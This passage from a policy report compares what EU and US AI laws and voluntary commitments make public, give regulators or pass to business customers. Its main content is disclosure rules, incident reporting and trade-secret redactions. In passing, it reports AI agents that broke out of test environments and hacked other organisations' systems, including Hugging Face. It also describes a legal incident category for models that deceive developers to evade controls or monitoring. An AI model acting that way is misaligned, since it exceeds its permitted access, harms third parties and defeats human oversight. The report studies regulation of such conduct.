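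On this point, OpenAI's stated policy is better than the one Anthropic has for new firms, but no better than the one Anthropic has for familiar evaluators. The contracts matter more than these statements, though. Reuters saw one that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but another person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what the companies consider vital trade secrets can overlap with what readers need to judge a risk.

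Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.

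The evaluators said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also acknowledged that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this influenced what they wrote and redacted. This pressure may be harder to fix than company control over the text, because even evaluators whose contract gives them full control know that the company decides whether to invite them back. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter asking for protection from retaliation as well as control over findings.

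### Some governments learn more than others

Some governments also get more access than others. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had set off a debate about AI and cybersecurity, to selected technology partners and security companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, could also examine it directly, but the European Commission could not, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

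The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos by then. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called them good exchanges but wouldn't say whether the Commission had asked for access, so it isn't clear that Anthropic refused. OpenAI had approached the Commission to offer access to its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber.

The Seoul definition of a home government doesn't explain the difference, because Anthropic is American and neither the UK nor the EU is its home government. Under these voluntary arrangements, a developer largely chooses which foreign officials to trust. It may have decent reasons to choose few, since each additional body with access to a model that is good at hacking is another place from which someone could steal it. Regnier gave no details of how the Commission would prevent such a theft.

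Hospitals in France and Britain face much the same hackers, but British officials could base their warnings to hospitals on their own tests of Mythos, while EU officials had to rely on what Anthropic told them or published. Some private firms could examine the model when the EU's AI regulator couldn't.

The Paris signatories want an existing international network of testing bodies to make evaluation results easier for other countries to obtain. That could particularly help smaller countries, few of which can afford a testing institute. But the signatories didn't commit anyone to hand over confidential results, so a ministry without its own testers would still depend on what another government or the company decides to pass on.

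## What does EU law send to regulators, to business customers and to the public?

The EU's AI Act gives developers less choice about what to disclose than the voluntary agreements do. Since 2 August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market have had to prepare information for regulators, for firms that build on the model, and for the public. Regulators can ask for the most information. The one document that every developer must publish covers training data, so it contains very little about AI's effects.

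### The four duties in Article 53

Article 53 is the main disclosure rule for these models, and the European Commission's edition of *Article 53* includes the amendments of July 2026.

A developer must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found. It has to hand this over only when the AI Office or a national authority asks. Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters (a measure of its size), training data, computing power and energy consumption. How much detail the developer must give depends on the model's size and risk.

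A model's developer must also give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties. The list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* is shorter. It covers intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements, and the type and origin of the training data, but not computing power or energy. It also includes the number of parameters, which developers of closed models often keep secret. Because Article 53 also protects trade secrets, a customer who asks for that number may not get it.

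This duty covers businesses that build on a model, but not those that buy a finished product. A hospital that builds its own appointment assistant on someone else's model is a downstream provider and should get the information. If the hospital buys a finished assistant from a software firm, Article 53 requires the model's provider to give the information to the software firm, not the hospital.

The other two duties concern copyright and training data. A developer must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, though Article 53 doesn't require it to publish the policy. The developer must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, using the AI Office's template.

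Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the duties to regulators and downstream providers if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on the model's usage. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, whose failures could do serious harm across the EU. The exemption makes sense for most of the technical documentation, since anyone can study an open model. But the weights don't show how much electricity training used, and Article 53 doesn't entitle anyone to that figure for exempt models.

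### A form without a column for the public

Most large developers show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with comments from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to The Decoder. A company that doesn't sign it has to find another way to show the Commission that it complies.

The Code's transparency chapter comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, on which a developer records everything in the two lists. Crosses beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, and no item is marked for the public. The table shows the minimum that the law itself requires for each audience on four items.

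| Item | AI Office and national authorities | Downstream providers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | On request | Not on the minimum list | No duty to publish |
| Energy use | On request | Not on the minimum list | No duty to publish |
| Intended uses | On request | Yes | No duty to publish |
| Training data | On request | Type, origin and how the developer selected it | A summary |

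Under the Code, developers should give downstream providers their part of the form without being asked, but officials have to request theirs. A national authority has to go through the AI Office, which must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and can ask only for the items it strictly needs. These limits protect companies from speculative requests. But if the AI Office never asks about a model, a start-up that builds on it may know more about it than the regulator. The Office did send developers requests for information in 2026, after AI agents had entered outside companies' systems.

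*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises the Code's other rules on the form. Developers should give downstream providers the information they ask for within 14 days. They must keep old versions of the form for ten years, so if a model causes an accident in 2030, investigators can check what its developer wrote about it in 2026.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) "encouraged" companies to "consider" whether they could disclose the documentation to the public, in whole or in part. A company that considered publishing and decided against it would therefore have done what the draft encouraged. Publication stayed optional in the final version, and Kyrychenko and colleagues point out that a company can publish part of the form, a summary or nothing.

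Energy figures are the information most likely to become public. In 2026, the Commission consulted on how to measure AI's energy use in training and daily operation. The responses could support an energy and emissions label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. A common method would help regulators even if the figures stayed confidential, because they can't compare two models if one developer counts cooling and the other doesn't.

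### Accidents and severe risks

*Article 55* also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test the models, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". It puts everything the developers hand over under the Act's confidentiality rules, and doesn't require them to tell the public or their business customers about an incident.

This is the plainest example of disclosure to government only, and there is a decent case for it. A developer that has just learned how attackers got round its safeguards shouldn't have to publish the method while it is still fixing the problem. That reason weakens once the developer has fixed the problem, but Article 55 sets no later date by which it must tell anyone else.

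The reports also omit much of what people would want to know about AI's effects. For instance, the number of users in a mental-health crisis is a statistic about millions of conversations, so it isn't obviously an "incident", and neither of the Act's two lists includes it. The lists also omit the total number of users and the jobs that customers hand over to the model. Developers of the most capable models must assess risks that arise from use, so some of this information may reach the AI Office in their risk assessments. For other models, even regulators get little information on impacts under Article 53.

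The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) adds two documents for the most capable models. One is a safety framework, which the AI Office should receive unredacted within five business days of its completion. The other is a model report, which describes a model's risks and what the developer has done about them.

The public may get summaries of both. Signatories agree to publish them if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove passages that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they needn't publish a report on a model that is as safe as one they have already assessed. This commitment is firmer than the encouragement to consider publishing the form. But the company makes the first judgement about what is necessary, much as it does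 under the Seoul commitments. Readers of a summary can't see what the company removed, though the AI Office can check because it has the full text.

### Do developers publish the training summaries?

The training summary is meant to help people enforce their rights. A novelist might want to know whether a company trained on a library of pirated books, or a patient whether it used posts from a health forum. Developers use the template to give general information about the model, its sources of data, and how they dealt with copyright and illegal content. They should list the main collections of data and describe the rest in words. A photographer with a small website may therefore learn that a company collected pictures from the web without learning whether it collected hers.

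For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for the summaries and graded those they found. In January 2026, they first searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. The duty to publish them already applied to new models, and many large developers had released updated models since it took effect. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required.

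The AI Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. January's result therefore shows how large developers behaved when they had a legal duty but faced no penalty, and they may behave differently now. The result is consistent with companies' uneven record on the voluntary commitments.

The researchers found four summaries from smaller developers, and a similar document that Microsoft didn't present as a summary. They split the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives a contact address. Documents earned a full point, half a point or nothing on each check, and important checks counted for more. The transparency score combined clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while the usefulness score covered how easily people could find and understand the document. One researcher scored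 each document and another verified the result.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The overall scores need some caution because they don't match the method the paper describes. For example, SmolLM's usefulness scores for each section average about 70%, not the reported 86%. Apertus comes first and Phi-4 a distant last either way, so the main finding holds.

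Microsoft's document was missing whole sections. Where the template asks whether the developer trained on public data, Microsoft answered that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Since Microsoft never called the document a public summary, the low score may reflect how confusing such documents are more than whether the company broke the law.

The good scores show that a developer with far less money than Google can fill in the template properly, but large developers might not find it as easy, because several of these projects had less to hide. Bria, for instance, trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little information. The scores are also based on the document alone, so a summary could score well and still leave out an embarrassing source.

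The summaries were also hard to find. They were on a dynamic web page, in a model's files, on a company's site and on Google Drive. Blankvoort and colleagues wanted a common place to publish them, which seems like the easiest improvement to make. A novelist should be able to find out whether a summary exists without needing research skills.

### The public database, and its closed section

The AI Act also creates a database of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess claims for benefits or help the police. It covers finished systems, not the models they are built on, which fall under Article 53. Anyone should be able to search most of the database for free.

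The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires the company providing each high-risk system to register its purpose, roughly how it works, which data it uses, where in the EU it is available and how to use it. Public authorities must also register their own use of such systems, with a summary of how they expect it to affect people's fundamental rights. This summary is the closest the AI Act comes to public disclosure of AI's effects, though it covers only expected effects.

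Private companies that use high-risk systems can choose whether to register. A rejected job applicant could look up a CV-sorting tool and read what it does, but she may not find out whether the employer that turned her down uses it. If a benefits office rejected her claim with the help of AI, she should be able to find the office's entry.

Police, migration, asylum and border systems are registered in a closed section of the EU database. According to the European Commission's edition of *Article 49*, only the Commission and certain national authorities can see it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a smuggler who knew exactly how a border system picks out vehicles could try to evade it.

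The closed entries also contain less information than the public ones. They leave out how the system works, which data it uses, its instructions for use and the summary of its effects on fundamental rights. The need to keep this information from smugglers can't explain the omissions, because smugglers can't see the closed section. Officials with access have other powers to demand documents, but the entries give them less information about a police system than the public can get about a CV-sorting tool.

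### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. One change concerns companies whose system falls into a high-risk category but who have concluded that it doesn't pose a significant risk, for example because it is a hiring tool that only sorts applications by date. These companies are exempt from most of the high-risk rules, so outsiders have good reason to want to check their reasoning.

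These companies still have to register, because the legislators considered registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But the Omnibus removed the requirements to list the EU countries where the system is available and to give "a short summary of the grounds" for deciding that the system isn't high-risk. The quoted requirement is from the older text, which the civil-liberties group Statewatch reproduces in its *Annex II*.

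The public can still see which legal exception a company relies on, but not why the company thinks the exception applies. The company must write down its reasoning, and national authorities can ask to see it. This is a clear but small shift from public to government-only disclosure, since the public summary of that reasoning would have been short and written in the company's favour. A trade union could still have used the summary to spot a weak argument and complain, whereas now it depends on an official to check the reasoning.

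The Omnibus also delayed the main rules until 2 December 2027 for hiring, benefits, policing and similar uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It didn't postpone the part of the Act that contains the registration rule, but that rule relies on the postponed rules to define which systems are high-risk, so a reasonably full database seems unlikely before December 2027.

Even then, the register will have gaps, because systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that sells the same hiring tool for years without a major redesign may never have to register it. However, systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

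One change gives the public more information about enforcement. The AI Office now supervises AI in very large online platforms and products that developers build on their own models, which would include many of the best-known chatbots. When it decides a case against such a product, it must publish the company's name, the main content of the decision and any fine. It must also publish its decision when it closes a case because it found no grounds to act. It can leave out confidential information, but the public will still learn that there was a case and how it ended.

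### Can citizens ask for the AI Office's files?

The EU's 2001 access-to-documents regulation lets any EU citizen or resident request documents held by the Commission, which includes the AI Office. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing the documents. An applicant who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then go to the European Ombudsman or the EU's General Court.

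The AI Act gives the Commission more reasons for caution, because Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code, inspections and national security. It makes an exception where EU trade-secrets law allows disclosure, as it does for some whistleblowing.

Suppose a resident near a data centre asks the AI Office how much electricity a company used to train its latest model. The Office may never have asked the company, and would then have no document to release. If the Office does have the figure, the company can argue that rivals could use it to estimate how much computing power went into the model. The resident could reasonably reply that Meta already publishes enough about its training runs for readers to make such an estimate, but might still not get the figure.

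A request probably has a better chance if it asks about the Office's own work, such as how many incident reports it has received or which developers it has asked for documents. The answers needn't reveal how any model works, and they would show whether the confidential route is in use. Some answers could still endanger an open investigation, so an applicant can't count on success.

Under the Omnibus, a company facing a decision against one of its AI products can see the Office's file on terms that protect other firms' secrets. This is a normal right of defence, but the Omnibus gives no matching right to a user who says the product harmed them.

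### Why the Act works this way

Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, attribute this arrangement to two EU principles, transparency and proportionality. The more sensitive the information, the fewer people receive it, and those who do must keep it confidential. On this view, the public gets a summary of the training data because people need it to enforce their rights, while regulators can get the details because they need them to supervise.

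The legislators also gave a practical reason for confidentiality, which the European Commission's edition of *Recital 167* links to "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. The same reasoning applies to companies, which will probably be more candid if they don't expect rivals to read what they write. This incentive matters less under a law than under a voluntary agreement, because the AI Office can fine a company that refuses to answer. But it still matters for information that officials can't request because they don't know it exists.

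The principle works only if companies are honest about what is sensitive. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes trade-secret claims as a difficulty in enforcing the Act, because companies can claim too much. A regulator with the full document can challenge such a claim, but a journalist with only the summary can't tell whether the missing information is a trade secret or just embarrassing to the company.

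Companies and outside researchers have found different faults with the result. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter but chose not to sign the transparency chapter. Blankvoort and colleagues, one of whom works at Mozilla, complain that the Commission settled the final template for training summaries in private. They couldn't find out why it included some questions and left out others that seemed just as sensible.

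The experts who wrote the Code probably could do little more to inform the public. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the California report's case for putting the public first, was vice-chair of the group that wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025). Yet the form in that chapter is for regulators and customers, because the chapter is meant to help companies comply with the parts of Article 53 that require disclosure to those two groups.

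As technology changes, the Commission can add items to the lists for regulators and downstream providers without a new law. If it decided that regulators should know how many people use each model, it could try to add that to Annex XI. But Article 53 gives it no similar power to make developers publish the number, so the Parliament and the member states would probably have to change the Act to require that.

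## What do American laws make public, and what do they keep with the state?

California requires the largest AI developers to publish more about severe risks than the EU's AI Act does but, like the EU, keeps accident reports confidential. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, but there is no federal equivalent.

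### Who and what SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

Nearly everything in the law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. If a chatbot's bad advice contributed to 60 suicides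 in a year, they wouldn't count, because they would be separate incidents.

| Document | Who prepares it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public, with redactions |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services |
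| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services |
| Yearly summary of incidents, from January 2027 | Office of Emergency Services | The Legislature and the Governor |

The Office of Emergency Services is the state body that coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes.

### The published documents

A large developer must publish its safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their voluntary frameworks without explaining why, and this rule addresses that problem. The rule doesn't stop a company from writing a vague framework that is easy to follow.

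The transparency report is due when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information is enough, so companies that already published thorough system cards probably had little extra work. Developers don't have to report how many people use the model, how it affects them or how much electricity it uses.

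The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and with reasonable grounds. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, CNA reported in September 2026. For the smallest company that the law counts as large, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may well worry it more.

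Companies may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. For example, a company might remove the test score at which it would stop releasing a model. If the company explains that it removed a threshold to protect public safety, a reader can at least ask a biologist whether the number would help anyone build a weapon.

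SB 53's redaction rule doesn't require a company to send the state the unredacted text. In the EU, the AI Office should receive unredacted frameworks from companies that sign the Code of Practice. In California, officials would have to ask for the redacted passage, and until they do, nobody outside the company can judge whether the redaction was justified.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. If this is right, publication matters for enforcement too, because journalists can notice that a company has broken its framework only if they can read the framework.

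### What stays with the state

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- access to a model's weights without permission, or theft of them, that results in death or injury
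- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 requires a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft leads to an injury, a death or a catastrophe.

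Incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, which normally lets people request documents from the state. The Office or the Attorney General may share the reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. This list does not include business customers or the people an incident harmed. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office, which must review companies' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

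Large developers also send the Office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. Only officials with a specific need to know may read them, and they are exempt from public-records requests too. Since the transparency report is due only when a model is released, these summaries may be the only information outsiders get about the risks of a model the company keeps for its own staff.

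The bill's earlier versions would have made this information public. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, said the July 2025 draft would force companies to assess the risks of models they used internally and publish the results, which no major developer was doing. The August draft still had a provision headed "Internal use assessment publication", according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). A month later, Newsom signed a law that requires companies to send summaries to the state instead.

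This is one of the clearest cases of disclosure moving from the public to a government, but the change happened between drafts of SB 53. Before the law, neither California nor anyone else had a right to see these assessments, so it gave the state new access without taking any away from the public.

From January 2027, the Office must write a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report goes to the Legislature and the Governor, and the law doesn't exempt it from public-records requests, so the public should be able to read it. It may not contain much, because, as KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* notes, only a few companies currently meet the thresholds of these state laws. If they reported two incidents in a year, the Office could hardly describe either one without readers guessing which company was involved. If the report lists no incidents,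 readers will need to know how high the threshold for reporting is, or they may conclude that nothing went wrong in 2026.

The report could also miss incidents that companies disclose only to the federal government. The Office may accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute for California's if it is at least as strict, even if that rule doesn't require companies to tell California anything. A company could then comply with SB 53 by choosing to follow the federal rule instead.

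### What the first year showed

The events of 2026 tested the definition of an incident more than the rules on publication. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked into other organisations' systems. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that campaigners wanted a lower threshold that would cover such cases. It describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophes, but deception of the developer can also count, even if no one is hurt. However, the developer first judges whether the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it has some reason to conclude that it doesn't.

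Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This would help because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, but monitoring alone wouldn't tell the public anything.

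The fullest review of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. Under the approach in the title, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies verify what the companies claim. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and credit it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. But they conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Verification seems to be the less developed part of the approach, since a year after the law passed they are still advising the state on basic questions, such as how detailed a framework should be and which incident reports officials should deal with first.

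The writers know the law well, partly because several are close to it. Scott Singer, the lead writer, was also a lead writer of the California report that first set out this approach. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another Anthropic. Given these ties, their criticisms are probably more telling than their praise.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough, so the legislature agreed to change it before she signed it in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026.

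New York's amended RAISE Act requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New Yorkers will therefore get documents that California already makes companies publish, but New York would still require companies to publish them if California repealed its law.

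New York's RAISE Act gives the state government more than it gives residents. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will receive the reports. The office can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York may be able to adjust some details without a new law. Like California, New York can accept federal standards for incident reporting in place of its own, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

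KPMG notes that Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits. In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* called mandatory transparency the right starting point in all three states, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for letting companies write their own frameworks and holding them to what they wrote, but it has little bearing on whether the public should be able to read about an accident that has already happened.

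### Who would see an auditor's findings?

In September 2026, Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for AI auditors. Neither requires developers to be audited, though an audit can reduce a developer's liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law will have to register with California's Government Operations Agency, which will publish information about them. The original deadline was January 2029, but Newsom has since ordered state agencies to speed up the work.

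The public will thus be able to look up who the auditors are, but not necessarily what they found. Each audit report must include the results and the measures needed to fix any problems, and the auditor must keep it for at least ten years. An investigator could therefore obtain the report after an accident, but a hospital would want to read it before deciding whether to buy the system.

Under California's recommendations of November 2026, licensed verification organisations would test large developers' models throughout development and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would partly make up for SB 53, which does not require developers to send the state unredacted documents. It would also widen the gap between what officials know and what the public knows, unless regulators published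 at least a summary.

Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the disclosure rules would also cover cases where a company loses control of its AI. According to CalMatters, the wider incident reports would go to government agencies, so the public would still depend on the yearly summary.

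Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state wants this partly because a model might design its own successor without human input, which *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls a potentially dangerous scenario. One argument for publishing the number is that voters may soon have to decide whether to limit this work. A company might object that the number could show rivals how it divides its computers between research and customers. A rounded figure, published some months late, would probably give voters most of what they need.

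The state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, after which the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance. Whether the Office published its findings would matter more for a model that a company used only internally, because hardly anyone would notice that order, while everyone would notice if a popular chatbot shut down.

None of this is binding yet. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

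### What Washington used to receive

The federal government had a right to more information in 2024 than it has now. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national defence, to make developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. California later adopted the same 10^26 threshold.

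The public could not read these reports, but it had the assurance that government officials were reading them. It lost that assurance when President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The review of new models that Trump created in June 2026 is voluntary.

CNA found in September 2026 that no broad federal law requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models if it hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Some older laws do apply, and they inform the public more directly than the new state laws do. A company listed on the stock market must disclose a cybersecurity incident in a public filing within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. But a company that finds during testing that its model deceives the staff supervising it may not have to tell the public if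 no data leaks and no investor is affected.

Several bills in Congress would change this. One would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Another, in the Senate, would create a legal duty of care and let the Secretary of Commerce seek evidence that companies are taking precautions, so it would mainly inform an official rather than the public.

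### A federal bill for the public

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Don Beyer introduced in March 2026 as H.R. 8094, would do much more for the public. It would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, decide what developers must publish and what they must submit only to the FTC.

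| | SB 53 | H.R. 8094 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, plus models with over 10 million monthly users or downloads, or with risky abilities |
| Subjects | Catastrophic risk | Also health, hiring, loans, education, elections and children |
| Where people can read the information | The company's website | The company's website and a central FTC site |
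| Can companies redact trade secrets? | Yes | Not on that ground alone |
| Status | In force | A bill |

The user threshold is a sensible addition because it would cover weaker but popular models, which the White House commitments of 2023 left out. The bill would require developers to disclose how their models perform in tests and what precautions they take with risky questions, including medical ones. A nurse could look up several models in one place, in the "consumer-friendly" format the bill requires.

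The bill is also unusual because it doesn't list commercial value alone as a reason to redact trade secrets. Companies could redact information to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law, and they would have to briefly identify and justify each redaction. They could make the same redactions in what they send to the FTC, so the agency wouldn't necessarily see the full text either.

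Even this bill would leave out most AI impacts. Developers would publish their procedures for monitoring and responding to incidents, but not the incidents themselves. They wouldn't have to publish how many people use a model, although the FTC would need a rough figure to apply the threshold. They would have to give information on the computing power used to run the model, and researchers might be able to estimate its electricity use from that. Fully open-source models would be exempt, even popular ones.

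H.R. 8094 had not become law when CNA surveyed the rules in September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passed, the FTC would have a year to write the rules, which would apply 90 days later.

### Laws about ordinary harm

California's November recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or children's mental health. Their co-authors told CalMatters that auditors who learn to test for catastrophes will find it easier to test for other harms later. California has separate laws on some of these harms. It also has a law on training data, AB 2013, which xAI has challenged in court on constitutional grounds.

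California's SB 243, a 2025 law, covers companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship or emotional support. From July 2027, the companies that run them must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year, and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports may not contain personal information, and the office must post the data on its website.

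This count of referrals reflects everyday use, comes from every company in the category, and will be public. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act produces anything like it for general-purpose models. But the count will be hard to interpret. If one app makes 20,000 referrals and another of the same size makes 5,000, the second may have happier users, or its software may miss most of the people in trouble. Someone who gets ten referrals is also counted ten times. To compare the apps, readers would need the number of users and the error rate of each company's method, but the law doesn't require companies to report either.

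It is also debatable how far the law covers a general assistant like ChatGPT, which many people use for companionship but which its maker also sells for many other uses. In September 2026, California added independent child-safety audits for companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Parents will benefit most directly if they can read at least the audits' conclusions.

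Disclosure duties about work fall on employers, who know better than AI developers why they dismissed someone. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that another California law from September 2026 requires employers to send workers a written notice if AI is responsible for mass layoffs. The notices go to the people who lost their jobs, but they don't give anyone the total number of jobs lost. A union could try to collect the notices and count them.

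The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or decided not to replace because of AI. The department would publish the results, which would provide a national total. Like H.R. 8094, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

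The figures would depend on each employer's own explanation of its job cuts. A company that cut jobs because sales were falling might credit AI to seem modern, while one that had replaced staff with AI might blame the economy to avoid controversy. The figures could also miss freelancers. If an agency gave half of a freelance translator's work to a chatbot, it wouldn't have laid anyone off, so her loss might not be counted.

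## Why do business customers learn more than consumers?

Laws set a minimum for what developers must disclose, but a large business customer can get more by refusing to sign until it has seen what it wants. A bank about to pay $2 million a year for a model can have a security engineer spend three days reading an audit report. For someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot, three days of their time is worth more than the subscription, and the developer would lose little if they cancelled.

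The bank also has more reason to ask. If its assistant gives a customer wrong advice about a mortgage, the customer will blame the bank, which may have to pay compensation even if it cannot recover the money from the developer. Wan and colleagues argue that businesses take on a model's risks when they build on it, so they want to compare suppliers' training data, risk tests and safeguards. Consumers are less able to use this information, so developers have less reason to provide it.

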